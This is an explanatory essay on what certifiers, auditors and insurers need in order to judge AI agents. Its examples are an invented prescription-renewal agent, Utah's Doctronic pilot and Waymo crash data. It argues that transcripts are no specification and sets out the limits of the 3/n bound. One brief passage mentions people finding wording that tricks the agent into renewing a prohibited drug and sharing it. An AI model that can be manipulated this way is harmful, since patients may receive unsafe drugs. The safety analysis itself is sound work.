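# Certifying, auditing and insuring autonomous systems: what a machine-checkable specification of behaviour would need to supply

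## What must a certifier, an auditor and an insurer each establish?

Certification, auditing and insurance are three ways for outsiders to judge a product. A certifier states in writing that the product meets certain requirements. An auditor gives an opinion on whether an organisation or a system has kept to certain criteria. An insurer agrees, for a price, to pay for a defined kind of loss. All three trades are older than software and now have to deal with autonomous systems, which act without a person approving each step. Examples include driverless trains and AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that use software tools to take actions such as looking up a record or sending an order.

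Engineers normally write down what safety software for aircraft or railways must do before they build it. Developers of AI agents often have no such document and instead have examples, such as training data, test runs and logs of past conduct. Whether examples are enough depends on what the reviewer has to establish, which differs between certifiers, auditors and insurers.

### What each reviewer decides

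*Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020) defines the terms that certifiers use. Certification begins with a requirement, which can be any "need or expectation that is stated", whether in a regulation, a standard or a technical specification. An assessor gathers evidence by testing, inspection or audit, and someone then decides whether it demonstrates that the product fulfils the requirement. The assessment body issues a statement only if the decision is positive. That statement is a certificate if the body is independent of the supplier and has no interest in the product as a user. The certificate's scope is the range of products or characteristics it covers. The body can suspend or withdraw the certificate when the product no longer meets the requirements.

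A certifier can wrongly approve an unsafe product or wrongly refuse a safe one. Approving an unsafe product harms people who relied on the certificate instead of checking for themselves, and the certificate alone gives them no legal guarantee. Refusing a safe product also does harm, though the victims are harder to find. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which considers whether software should renew prescriptions, cites an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

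Regulators who approve products do much the same work, although the standards differ on how to classify them. ISO/IEC count a regulator that protects consumers among the bodies representing users, which makes its assessments "second-party". ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) list statutory and regulatory audits as third-party. Both classifications place the regulator outside the company that built the system.

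An audit is a process of gathering information and judging objectively how far an object fulfils its requirements. ISO/IEC note that somebody must define the requirements before the audit starts, because otherwise the auditor cannot know which information to collect. ISO's guidelines allow the requirements to come from an organisation's own policies as well as from the law, so a company can pass an audit against a weak policy that it wrote itself.

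Accountants who give opinions on matters other than past financial statements call the job an assurance engagement. APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2015), from the Australian board that sets ethical standards for accountants, defines it as one in which the practitioner gathers enough evidence to express a conclusion that raises other people's confidence in something measured against criteria. ICPAK's *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025) describes two levels of assurance for sustainability reports. "Reasonable" assurance takes more work and ends in a positive statement, roughly "the system complied", while "limited" assurance ends in a negative one, roughly "we found nothing to suggest that it did not". A certifier often uses an audit as evidence, but the auditor decides only which opinion the evidence supports. If the opinion is wrong, boards, customers and regulators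 act on false confidence, and the auditor may be held responsible for careless work.

An insurer needs to know which losses the system will cause, how often and at what cost, well enough to decide whether to offer cover and at what premium. It can insure an unsafe system if the premium is high enough for the risk. If it sets the premium too low, it pays the difference from its own capital, and if it sets it too high, it loses the customer, who may then operate without cover. The definition of the loss matters as much as the premium, because the developer or the injured person bears any harm the definition excludes.

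### An agent that renews prescriptions

Suppose a company has built an AI agent to renew repeat prescriptions. A patient who has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for years asks for another three months' supply. The agent reads the pharmacy's dispensing history, asks the patient some questions, and either sends the renewal to the pharmacy or passes the request to a clinician. The company offers reviewers 10,000 transcripts of past requests. Clinicians have read them all and judged the agent's actions acceptable in every one. Nobody has written down the rule the agent follows or the rule the clinicians used to judge it.

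The company is invented, but a similar system has operated in Utah since December 2025. The state gives firms temporary relief from particular rules so they can test AI products. The terms for one firm, Doctronic, are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the prescription with a national dispensing database, and the patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. The software may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, counts 192 permitted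 drugs.

Human review shrinks in stages. Physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every decision after it is made, and from then on they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public status page, still placed the pilot in the first stage. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated cases where software and clinicians disagreed as "minor-to-moderate risk" or lower.

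None of this is certification, and the agreement disclaims any approval or endorsement. When the state's medical licensing board urged immediate suspension, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that its task was to judge whether a company could use AI "safely enough to merit temporary regulatory relief". The state kept the programme but dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). In October 2026 it announced a second renewal pilot, by August AI, initially covering about 148 drugs. FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the state also announced a network of third-party evaluators, which brings its scheme a little closer to certification in the ISO/IEC sense.

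A certifier who met the invented agent would ask: *which stated requirements does it fulfil, and for which drugs, which patients and which version of the software would the certificate hold?*

An auditor must establish whether the agent's renewals over the past quarter met criteria set before the audit began. In Utah, Doctronic must log every decision point, and its monthly reports must give the numbers of accepted and denied requests, the rate of agreement between software and physicians, and excerpts from a random sample of cases. An auditor could use these records as evidence, and the drug list and agreed procedures as criteria. At the invented company, the auditor would have plenty of records but would have to ask for the criteria.

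An insurer would ask: *how often will a renewal lead to a loss that the policy covers, and how large will the loss be?* The arithmetic is simple once somebody knows the rates. Say that one renewal in 100,000 leads to a successful claim and that the average claim costs $200,000. The expected cost is then

$200,000 ÷ 100,000 = $2 per renewal,

to which the insurer adds a margin for expenses, profit and the chance that the estimate is wrong. At one claim in 20,000 renewals, the expected cost is $10. Those claim figures are made up, but Doctronic's fee is real: $4 per renewal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. A business with that fee could afford cover at the lower claim rate and not at the higher one.

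Becker's Hospital Review also reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the software to the same standard of accountability as a physician. The amount an insurer might have to pay under such a policy depends partly on what patients can claim. Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewal decisions. If a court would have enforced the cap, that change would turn a loss of a few hundred dollars into an ordinary malpractice claim, even if the agent's behaviour stayed the same.

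### The terms reviewers use

Six terms recur in every field that approves safety-related systems.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the renewal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural specification | A statement of what a system must, may and must not do, covering situations that have not yet occurred | "The agent must not renew a drug outside the approved list." |
| Transcript (also log or trace) | A record of what a system received and did in one episode | One patient's photograph of a pill bottle, her answers, and the agent's 90-day renewal |
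| Verification | Showing that a system meets its specification | A program compares every renewal with the drug list and finds no drug outside it |
| Validation | Showing that the specification describes what people actually need | Pharmacists ask whether a certain heart drug belongs on the list at all |
| Traceability | A documented link from each hazard to a requirement, and from each requirement to the design and its tests | Bleeding on a blood thinner; a duty to ask about new painkillers; the code that asks; a test in which the patient answers yes |
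| Assurance level | A grade that depends on the harm a failure could cause and fixes how much evidence reviewers require | The check for dangerous drug interactions needs far more evidence than the reminder message |

A case from Utah shows the difference between verification and validation. The original list included flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, so software that renewed it for the right patient at the right dose would have complied with the list. After members of the state's pharmacy and medicine boards raised concerns, the Office proposed removing the drug. If including it was a mistake, the mistake was in the specification, and checking renewals against the list would not have revealed it.

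*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes a US Federal Aviation Administration scheme that makes the same distinction in different terms. It calls for "intent" (the defined behaviour is the behaviour people want), which matches validation, and "correctness" (the product behaves as defined), which matches verification. It also calls for "acceptability" (whatever the product contains beyond its defined behaviour has no unacceptable effect on safety). ISO/IEC defines validation and verification differently, so that validation can confirm a claim about a future use and verification a claim about events that have already happened. The table uses both terms in their engineering sense.

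Assurance levels exist because applying the strictest checks everywhere is impractical. Tambon and colleagues point to the main standards for industrial electronics, road vehicles and airborne software, all of which tie their requirements to the risk that a component carries. The grades are called design assurance levels (DAL) in aviation and safety integrity levels (SIL) in industry and rail. Utah has no such scale for the renewal software, but it similarly varies the checks by drug. The May memorandum calls for a structured set of screening questions before each refill of three blood-thinning drugs, and any worrying answer sends the request to a physician.

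### Examples, prose and checkable rules

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between classical software, which gets its behaviour from instructions, and learned components, which get theirs from data. An agent built on a language model falls in the second category. Its reviewers could still hold it to written rules about what it is allowed to do, even though those rules didn't produce its behaviour, just as a hospital holds a doctor to written rules without having programmed the doctor.

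A reviewer can receive a description of permitted behaviour in three forms, all of which can be illustrated with the drug chlorthalidone. It is a diuretic for high blood pressure that can disturb the balance of salts in the blood.

*Examples.* The company hands over, say, 200 transcripts in which the agent renewed chlorthalidone or declined to, along with the clinicians' approval of each. The standard is whatever those cases have in common. Doctronic relied partly on such evidence in its application to the state, reporting that its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of 500 telehealth encounters, though these were urgent-care visits rather than renewals.

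A prose policy is a standard written in ordinary language for people to interpret. The Utah agreement requires cases to go to a physician if they fall outside established guidelines, present "clinical complexity" or raise safety concerns. A clinician has to decide whether a patient on chlorthalidone who mentions leg cramps is such a case. The agreement also refers to "predetermined safety thresholds", but the clause gives no figures.

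*Rules a program can check* are precise enough for software to decide, from the data in a given case, whether the agent complied. Examples are "the drug is on the list" and "the supply is for 30, 60 or 90 days". The May memorandum proposes a rule that is nearly precise enough. Chlorthalidone patients would have a basic metabolic panel, a blood test covering salts and kidney function, on file "within 30 days of the first refill", and see a physician at day 90. Before a program could apply this rule, somebody would have to settle whether the 30 days run before or after the refill, and how late a "day 90" visit may be. The program could then confirm that a test result was on file, but it would need a further rule, with numerical limits, to decide whether the result was good enough to justify the renewal.

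## Why is a set of past transcripts not a specification?

The 10,000 transcripts from the invented renewal company record what its agent did for 10,000 patients. Reviewers also need to know what the agent should do for the next patient, who will differ from all of them in some way. The transcripts fit more than one rule for getting from the old cases to the new one, so somebody has to choose the rule.

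### Many rules fit the same record

Suppose no patient in the transcripts was over 80, and compare two rules:

- Renew if the drug is on the approved list and the patient reports no new symptoms. Otherwise, pass the request to a clinician.
- Do the same, but pass every request from a patient over 80 to a clinician.

Two rules for renewing prescriptions can both match 10,000 transcripts from younger patients, yet one allows an 84-year-old woman to renew her blood-pressure tablets and the other forbids it. Rereading the transcripts won't show which rule is right, and neither will collecting another 10,000 from younger patients. A larger sample can improve an estimate of how often the agent goes wrong with patients like those in the record, but it doesn't determine the rule for anyone else.

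The transcripts have gaps besides age. If ten yes-or-no facts about a patient matter, such as whether she has kidney disease or has recently left hospital, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of patient. Even if the transcripts covered 1,000 of them, the correct action for each of the other 24 could be to renew or to refer. That leaves 2²⁴ rules, almost 17 million, that match the transcripts perfectly. Most of these rules are absurd, but a pharmacist needs medical knowledge that isn't in the transcripts to reject them.

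Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to recover rules from recordings of working software. In *Mining Specifications* (2002), Ammons, Bodík and Larus recorded the order in which programs called certain functions and used a learning algorithm to infer which orders were correct. They explain the limits of this approach with a theorem by E. Mark Gold about a program that receives an endless series of permitted sequences, one at a time, and must eventually settle on the right rule. Gold proved that no program can do this for every rule that a finite-state machine (a diagram of states and the allowed steps between them) can express. The difficulty is that any finite batch of examples from an infinite set also fits some finite set. Transcripts of patients with one, two and three renewals in a row fit both "at most three renewals" and "any number of renewals". If the true limit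 is three, no permitted example will ever rule out "any number".

Gold's theorem applies to AI agents too. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built a finite-state machine from each of twelve public collections of agent transcripts, recording which action followed which. The machines had only 7 to 43 states, but they matched new transcripts from the same collections almost perfectly and helped predict which runs would fail. However, Cho and colleagues state that they recovered only the observed order of actions, since nobody can identify the underlying rule from examples of this kind. They built the machines from failed runs as well as successful ones, so a run can fit a machine and still be wrong.

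If a reviewer put the 84-year-old's request to the agent ten times and got ten identical answers, this would show that the agent is consistent, but not that its examples or instructions settled the question. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports a test in which coding models received task descriptions with information missing. On one set of short Python tasks, the models wrote ten programs that all behaved the same way for between 50.3 and 73.0 per cent of the incomplete descriptions. In those cases, the models had settled on one of several possible readings.

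Another version of the agent might settle on a different reading. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained models that scored equally well on test data resembling their training data. The models behaved differently from one another on specially designed cases, even when their training differed only in the random seed, an arbitrary number used to start the process. This happened in medical imaging and in predictions from health records, among other uses. Two versions of the renewal agent could likewise agree on every logged patient and disagree about the 84-year-old.

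### What the clinicians' approval leaves out

The clinicians judged every action in the 10,000 transcripts acceptable, so the record contains no example of a forbidden action. Referrals do not provide one either, because approval of the agent's decision to refer a patient to a clinician does not show that renewing would have been wrong.

Examples of wrong behaviour would help a lot. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, studied a mathematical model in which a program receives samples from an unknown set of valid strings and must learn to produce all the unseen valid strings and no invalid ones. For most collections of possible sets, a large class of programs cannot do this from valid samples alone. Adding invalid samples makes it possible for any collection whose members can be listed. The result assumes that the number of samples grows without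 limit, so it gives no guarantee for 10,000 transcripts, but it suggests that the company should collect refusals.

*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that learns safety rules from transcripts. The program starts with expert-written rules, transcripts that people have labelled safe or unsafe, and 16 to 24 yes-or-no tests for each field of use, such as whether a command destroys files. It then edits the rules to separate the safe transcripts from the unsafe ones. On 291 transcripts of agents that run code or act in physical settings, the edited rules scored 0.98 and 0.93 on F1, a measure that reaches 1 when the rules flag every unsafe transcript and no safe one. Transcripts are clearly useful for improving a specification, but here people had already supplied a first draft and the vocabulary to write it in.

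Mistakes in the transcripts also become precedents. Suppose a patient on chlorthalidone mentioned leg cramps, the agent renewed her prescription anyway, and a tired clinician approved it. If the transcripts are the standard, the next renewal like it would comply. Ammons and colleagues dealt with errors by assuming that common behaviour is usually correct and discarding rare behaviour. That is risky where safety depends on rare cases. If three patients in 10,000 reported unusual bruising on a blood thinner and the agent referred all three, this method could discard those referrals.

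Rules inferred from software have often been wrong. Le Goues and Weimer, in *Specification Mining With Few False Positives* (2009), put the share of false rules from earlier tools at 90 to 99 per cent. One tool inferred 2,808 rules from a million lines of Java code, of which 13 were real. Le Goues and Weimer cut the share of false rules to 5 per cent in their strictest setting by giving some examples more weight than others. They based the weights on evidence from outside the examples' sequences of actions, such as how much of the project the programmer had written and how recently anyone had changed the code.

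Transcripts also don't show which hazard a behaviour is meant to prevent. Say the agent greets every patient on a blood thinner and then asks about new painkillers. It asks because some painkillers raise the risk of bleeding, and it greets patients to be polite, but the transcripts show only that it does both. A developer who wanted a shorter conversation could delete either one without learning from the transcripts that deleting the question was dangerous. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau et al., 2021) describes a similar problem in aircraft software that uses machine learning. Engineers can trace a line of ordinary code to the requirement it implements, but they cannot do this for the numbers a model learns in training.

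### Similar in what respect?

The company could promise that its agent will renew only when a request is similar to one that clinicians have approved, but somebody would then have to define "similar". The 84-year-old is five years older than a patient in the transcripts who takes the same tablet at the same dose. Another patient, aged 50, matches an approved patient in everything except a new diagnosis of kidney disease. To decide which request is closer to the record, a program needs a rule for how many years of age count as much as one diagnosis. Setting that number is a medical judgement, and once the company has written it down, it has written part of a specification. Delseny and colleagues list the same difficulty among the drawbacks of learning methods that compare a new case with its neighbours, because distance can be hard to define when cases have many features.

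The amount of detail kept from a transcript also matters. Cho and colleagues reduce each message to a short label, such as the name of the tool that the agent used. If the renewal agent had a single tool for sending renewals, renewing an approved drug and renewing a prohibited one would get the same label. *Agents as Software* (2026) gives an example in which an agent hands work to a second agent and releases a shared resource. One way of simplifying the log places the release before the second agent starts, and another places it after the second agent finishes. The same run complies with the specification in one version and violates it in the other, so the method used to simplify the log needs a precise definition too.

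### Why a car safety standard expects more than examples

Engineers who follow ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, identify hazards, set a safety goal for each, and refine the goals into requirements for hardware and software. At each step, they verify the new design against the specification from the step before. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) argues, following Spanfelner and others, that this procedure assumes a complete specification of each component's behaviour. A training set cannot replace that specification, because it is necessarily incomplete and nobody can tell from it whether the component will always avoid the hazards. Training does not count as verification either, because the training procedure adjusts the model until it fits the examples.

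Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, estimated what engineers lose without a specification. They judged which of the standard's verification and testing methods would still work without one, giving more weight to the methods it strongly recommends.

| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the software | 50% | 52% |
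| A specification, but people cannot interpret the software | 26% | 97% |

An agent built on a language model is hard to interpret, so the lower row is the best its developer can hope for at present. That row is still encouraging, because almost every testing method remains available when there is a specification. Salay and Czarnecki give no score for software that is hard to interpret and also has no specification, like the invented company's.

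The standards have changed since then, but they have not moved towards accepting data without a specification. ISO 26262 still does not explicitly mention deep neural networks, according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), which finds the fullest guidance on machine learning in a newer document, ISO/PAS 8800. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 derive safety requirements for the AI component from several sources, including the vehicle's functional requirements and a definition of the possible inputs. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that this assumes somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into figures that engineers can check, which is not the case for cars that drive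 themselves under limited conditions.

### Functions that nobody can fully specify

Developers can reasonably reply to Salay and his colleagues that they use learning precisely where they can't write the rule. Delseny and colleagues illustrate this with the word "pedestrian". A dictionary defines it as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" fixes that, but "person" then needs a definition, which leads to "human", and so on. A camera also supplies only pixels. Vidot and colleagues make the same point about describing a runway in every kind of weather and light.

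Delseny and colleagues conclude that in such cases the training data must count as part of the specification and meet the same standards as the rest, such as correctness and completeness. Salay and colleagues also accept that people define some categories partly by example, and that learning may be the only way to build software that recognises them. The reply works for pedestrians, but it covers only part of what the renewal agent does. Judging "clinical complexity" and reading a blurred photograph of a pill bottle are like recognising a pedestrian, but checking whether a drug is on a list doesn't require learning from examples.

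Salay and Czarnecki would have developers separate the two kinds of task. If engineers can specify a safety requirement completely, they should program it. For the rest, they should write the strongest partial specification they can. In its simplest form, this is a condition that must hold for every input *I* and the system's output *F(I)*:

if *I* meets condition A, then *I* and *F(I)* together must meet condition B.

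Salay and Czarnecki's example of a partial specification is that a pedestrian must be less than 8 feet tall. This rule excludes some false detections, including ones that no test has yet produced, even though it does not define a pedestrian. For the renewal agent, a partial specification could require a referral whenever a patient on a blood thinner reports bleeding. It could also require the same decision when only the patient's name changes, a type of condition that Salay and Czarnecki call an invariant. Once clinicians had decided what the rule should be, one sentence would close the gap at age 80.

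The other half of their remedy is written requirements for the data. The examples should cover the range of possible inputs, with more examples where an error would do more harm. The renewal company might have to include a minimum number of patients over 80, or with kidney disease, before anyone relied on its transcripts for those groups.

Requirements of this sort are hard to write. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people, including developers, a requirements engineer, a safety manager and two academics. They came mostly from five companies, in fields such as cars and telecommunications. Six described a lack of requirements for how varied the data should be, or of criteria for whether it was complete. One interviewee recalled an instruction to collect data in "varying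 weather conditions" and asked, "What does that mean?" Five said that the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance on developing learned models.

Ten interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, and company contacts suggested the participants. But the complaints are specific, and they point to a weakness in the remedy, because a company that cannot say what its transcripts should cover will struggle to show that they cover enough.

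### What courts add to past cases

Judges in countries such as England and the United States have built much of the law from past cases, but a company can't specify a system's behaviour in the same way from transcripts alone, because a court's record includes the reasoning behind a decision as well as the facts and the outcome. In 1932 Britain's House of Lords heard the case of May Donoghue, who said she had fallen ill after finding a decomposed snail in her ginger beer. The majority held that a manufacturer owes consumers a duty of care when nobody is likely to inspect the product before it reaches them. In 1935 the Privy Council applied that reasoning to a man who had developed a skin disease from chemicals in his woollen underwear. A program that compared only the facts of the two cases would have found little in common between them.

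Judges explain which facts mattered. Courts also reject claims, so their records show which claims fail as well as which succeed, and opposing lawyers argue about whether an earlier case really resembles the new one. Higher courts can overrule mistakes. Even so, people often have to wait for a judgment to learn what the law requires of them, whereas the renewal agent has to act while the patient is waiting.

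The company could borrow some of these practices. Clinicians could give a reason for each decision and mark the renewals they would have refused, and a senior pharmacist could overrule old approvals. A note such as "refer, because she is over 80 and her last kidney test was a year ago" would be nearly a written rule.

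## How much can a clean record prove?

The renewal company's transcripts don't show what its agent should do for new kinds of patient. The company could still use them to make the more modest argument that bad renewals must be rare, because clinicians checked 10,000 renewals and found nothing wrong. Statisticians can work out how rare if certain conditions hold.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose each request has the same chance *p* of going wrong, independently of the others. The chance that *n* requests in a row go well is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 1 in 1,000, the chance of 10,000 clean requests in a row would be about 1 in 22,000. If *p* were 1 in 100,000, it would be about 90 per cent. A clean record of that length is therefore strong evidence against the first rate and almost no evidence against the second.

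By convention, statisticians draw the line at 5 per cent. They look for the rate at which a clean record would have exactly that chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

For 10,000 clean transcripts, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03 per cent, or 300 bad renewals per million. The true rate may be much lower, but the record alone doesn't show that. If every bad renewal led to a claim of $200,000, the average in the earlier example, an insurer that priced for the upper bound would need $60 per renewal, whereas Doctronic charges $4. It would take 300,000 clean renewals to support the example's lower claim rate of one in 100,000. Assuming one renewal per patient, a clean record for the first 250 patients in Utah, the stage with the closest human review, would give an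 upper bound of 1.2 per cent.

The 95 per cent figure means that if the rate were above 0.03 per cent, a record this clean would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below 0.03 per cent.

### Targets that testing cannot reach

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider it reasonable for aviation to target less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. If one critical system only just met this target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating this rate takes 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years.

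Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. An observer who has no prior opinion of a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To give even odds for a billion hours, the observer would need to have watched it run for a billion hours without failing.

Extrapolating the fall in a program's failure rate as engineers fix bugs does not avoid the need for impractically long testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to get the chance of failure on a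 ten-hour flight down to one in a billion, and the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs and can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target drops to 1.3 years. The renewal agent is closer to this than a flight computer is, because the company could simulate requests much faster than patients send them. But someone still has to decide whether each answer is right, which can take longer than producing it. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap simulation has made very long tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator and whatever marks the answers can be trusted.

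Car safety targets are less extreme. American road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars, driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years. Once deaths occur, measuring a rate like this to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

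In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Jones (2025) calls the 400-year figure "just silly" because 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the same distance in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but Kalra and Paddock asked what developers could demonstrate before selling the cars to the public, and Jones's 100,000 cars would already be on the road. Kalra and Paddock also found that a few million miles would be enough for a demonstration based on injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths.

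### What the bound takes for granted

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the runs are independent, that the system and its conditions of use stay the same, and that somebody notices every failure. None of this is safe to assume for an AI agent.

Suppose the 10,000 transcripts came from 500 patients who each renewed 20 times, and the agent treats a given patient much the same way every time. The company then has closer to 500 independent runs, and the bound rises to 0.6 per cent. Failures can also occur together. A model update might introduce a mistake about one drug, which would affect everyone who takes it. New customers might come from a single clinic whose records all contain the same error. A person who finds wording that gets a prohibited drug renewed can use it again and tell others.

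Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated how doubts about independence affect an assessor's confidence. As clean runs accumulated, the confidence that a cautious assessor could justify rose at first but eventually fell towards zero. This happens because a long clean record could result from reliable software or from a long spell of easy conditions. If the assessor never quite rules out easy conditions, an extremely long clean record starts to favour that explanation.

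An update also means that the old transcripts describe a different system. On a strict reading, *n* goes back to zero, so Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the period between significant updates. A company that handled 10,000 renewals a month and updated its model every month would never get its bound below 0.03 per cent.

The bound applies to the average failure rate across all patients in the record, so it can hide a high failure rate in a small group. If only ten of the 10,000 patients were over 80, the bound for that age group would be 26 per cent (calculated with the full formula, because 3/*n* is too rough for so few cases). That would be the relevant bound if the company started serving nursing homes. An adversary makes the problem worse by choosing the conditions, since someone who knows how to trigger a flaw that affects one ordinary request in ten million can trigger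 it with every request.

Unnoticed failures are probably the hardest problem for the renewal company. Its clinicians read the transcripts but do not see what happens to the patients afterwards. Someone who bleeds after a bad renewal may go to a hospital that never contacts the company, and anyone who tricks the agent into supplying drugs has a reason not to report it. If reviewers catch only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 0.06 per cent. The share they catch could fall if an update makes the agent's mistakes sound more plausible, or if the company takes on many patients with dementia, who may be less likely to report side effects.

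Even when someone notices a failure, the log may not record enough about it. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor in a car, which can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. If the log doesn't distinguish these two kinds of failure, an assessor who tries to be cautious may still be far too optimistic. In one of their examples, an assessor who distinguished them needed about a thousand times as many further clean runs to regain confidence after a single failure as one who didn't. The renewal company should likewise record wrong renewals separately from unnecessary referrals.

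### Driverless cars and insurance claims

The best case for relying on a record comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In a study led by Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, Waymo (2023) reported no bodily injury claims over 3.8 million miles driven in San Francisco and Phoenix with nobody behind the wheel. By the 3/*n* rule, the rate was below about 0.8 claims per million miles.

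Waymo (2024) reported on a second study with Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles in those two cities as well as Los Angeles and Austin. The comparison group came from Swiss Re's records of human drivers, which Coverager's *Waymo releases new study with Swiss Re* puts at more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles.

| Type of claim | Waymo's claims | Reduction against all human drivers | Reduction against drivers of newer cars with safety aids |
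|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 92% | 90% |

Two injury claims are enough to support a conclusion because the percentages imply that human drivers would have caused about 25 over the same distance. With two failures instead of none, the 3 in the 3/*n* rule becomes about 6.3, which gives an upper bound of 0.25 claims per million miles. Human drivers average about one, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference.

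Waymo took part in both studies, so an independent check was valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States, compared federal crash reports on automated vehicles with police reports on human drivers in the same areas and years. According to Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, against 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68 per cent lower, and the rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower. These figures include crashes that other drivers caused, so they are a stricter test of Waymo than liability claims are.

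Unequal reporting could have biased the comparison between driverless cars and human drivers. Operators of driverless cars must report even minor incidents, while CBT News cites an IIHS estimate that human drivers fail to report half of their property-damage crashes and a third of their injury crashes. The researchers therefore read the reports on automated vehicles and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By their estimate, 22 per cent of 736 reported crashes met that standard, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

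The results varied a lot by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Jacobs adds that the cars did not use highways and mostly kept to slower streets, and that the human rate includes crashes by drunk and tired drivers.

Driving records work well as evidence because crashes are hard to miss. They cause damage and often injure someone who has reason to complain to an insurer or the police, so the evidence doesn't depend on the developer's own judgement. Waymo had also driven 200 million miles by February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Its cars operate only in areas that it has mapped, so next month's driving will be much like last month's. A few million clean miles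 are enough to show that the cars beat a human rate of one injury claim per million miles, but showing that they beat the human death rate takes 275 million, more than Waymo had driven by then.

Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, an association of American mutual insurers, is still asking for credible data on the causes and costs of losses before its members price automated miles differently.

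The renewal company could imitate parts of this by comparing its agent with physicians who renew the same drugs, following patients through hospital records, and sticking to a short list of drugs. Linking a bad renewal to a stroke months later would still be much harder than linking a car to a dented door.

### Counting evidence from before the trial

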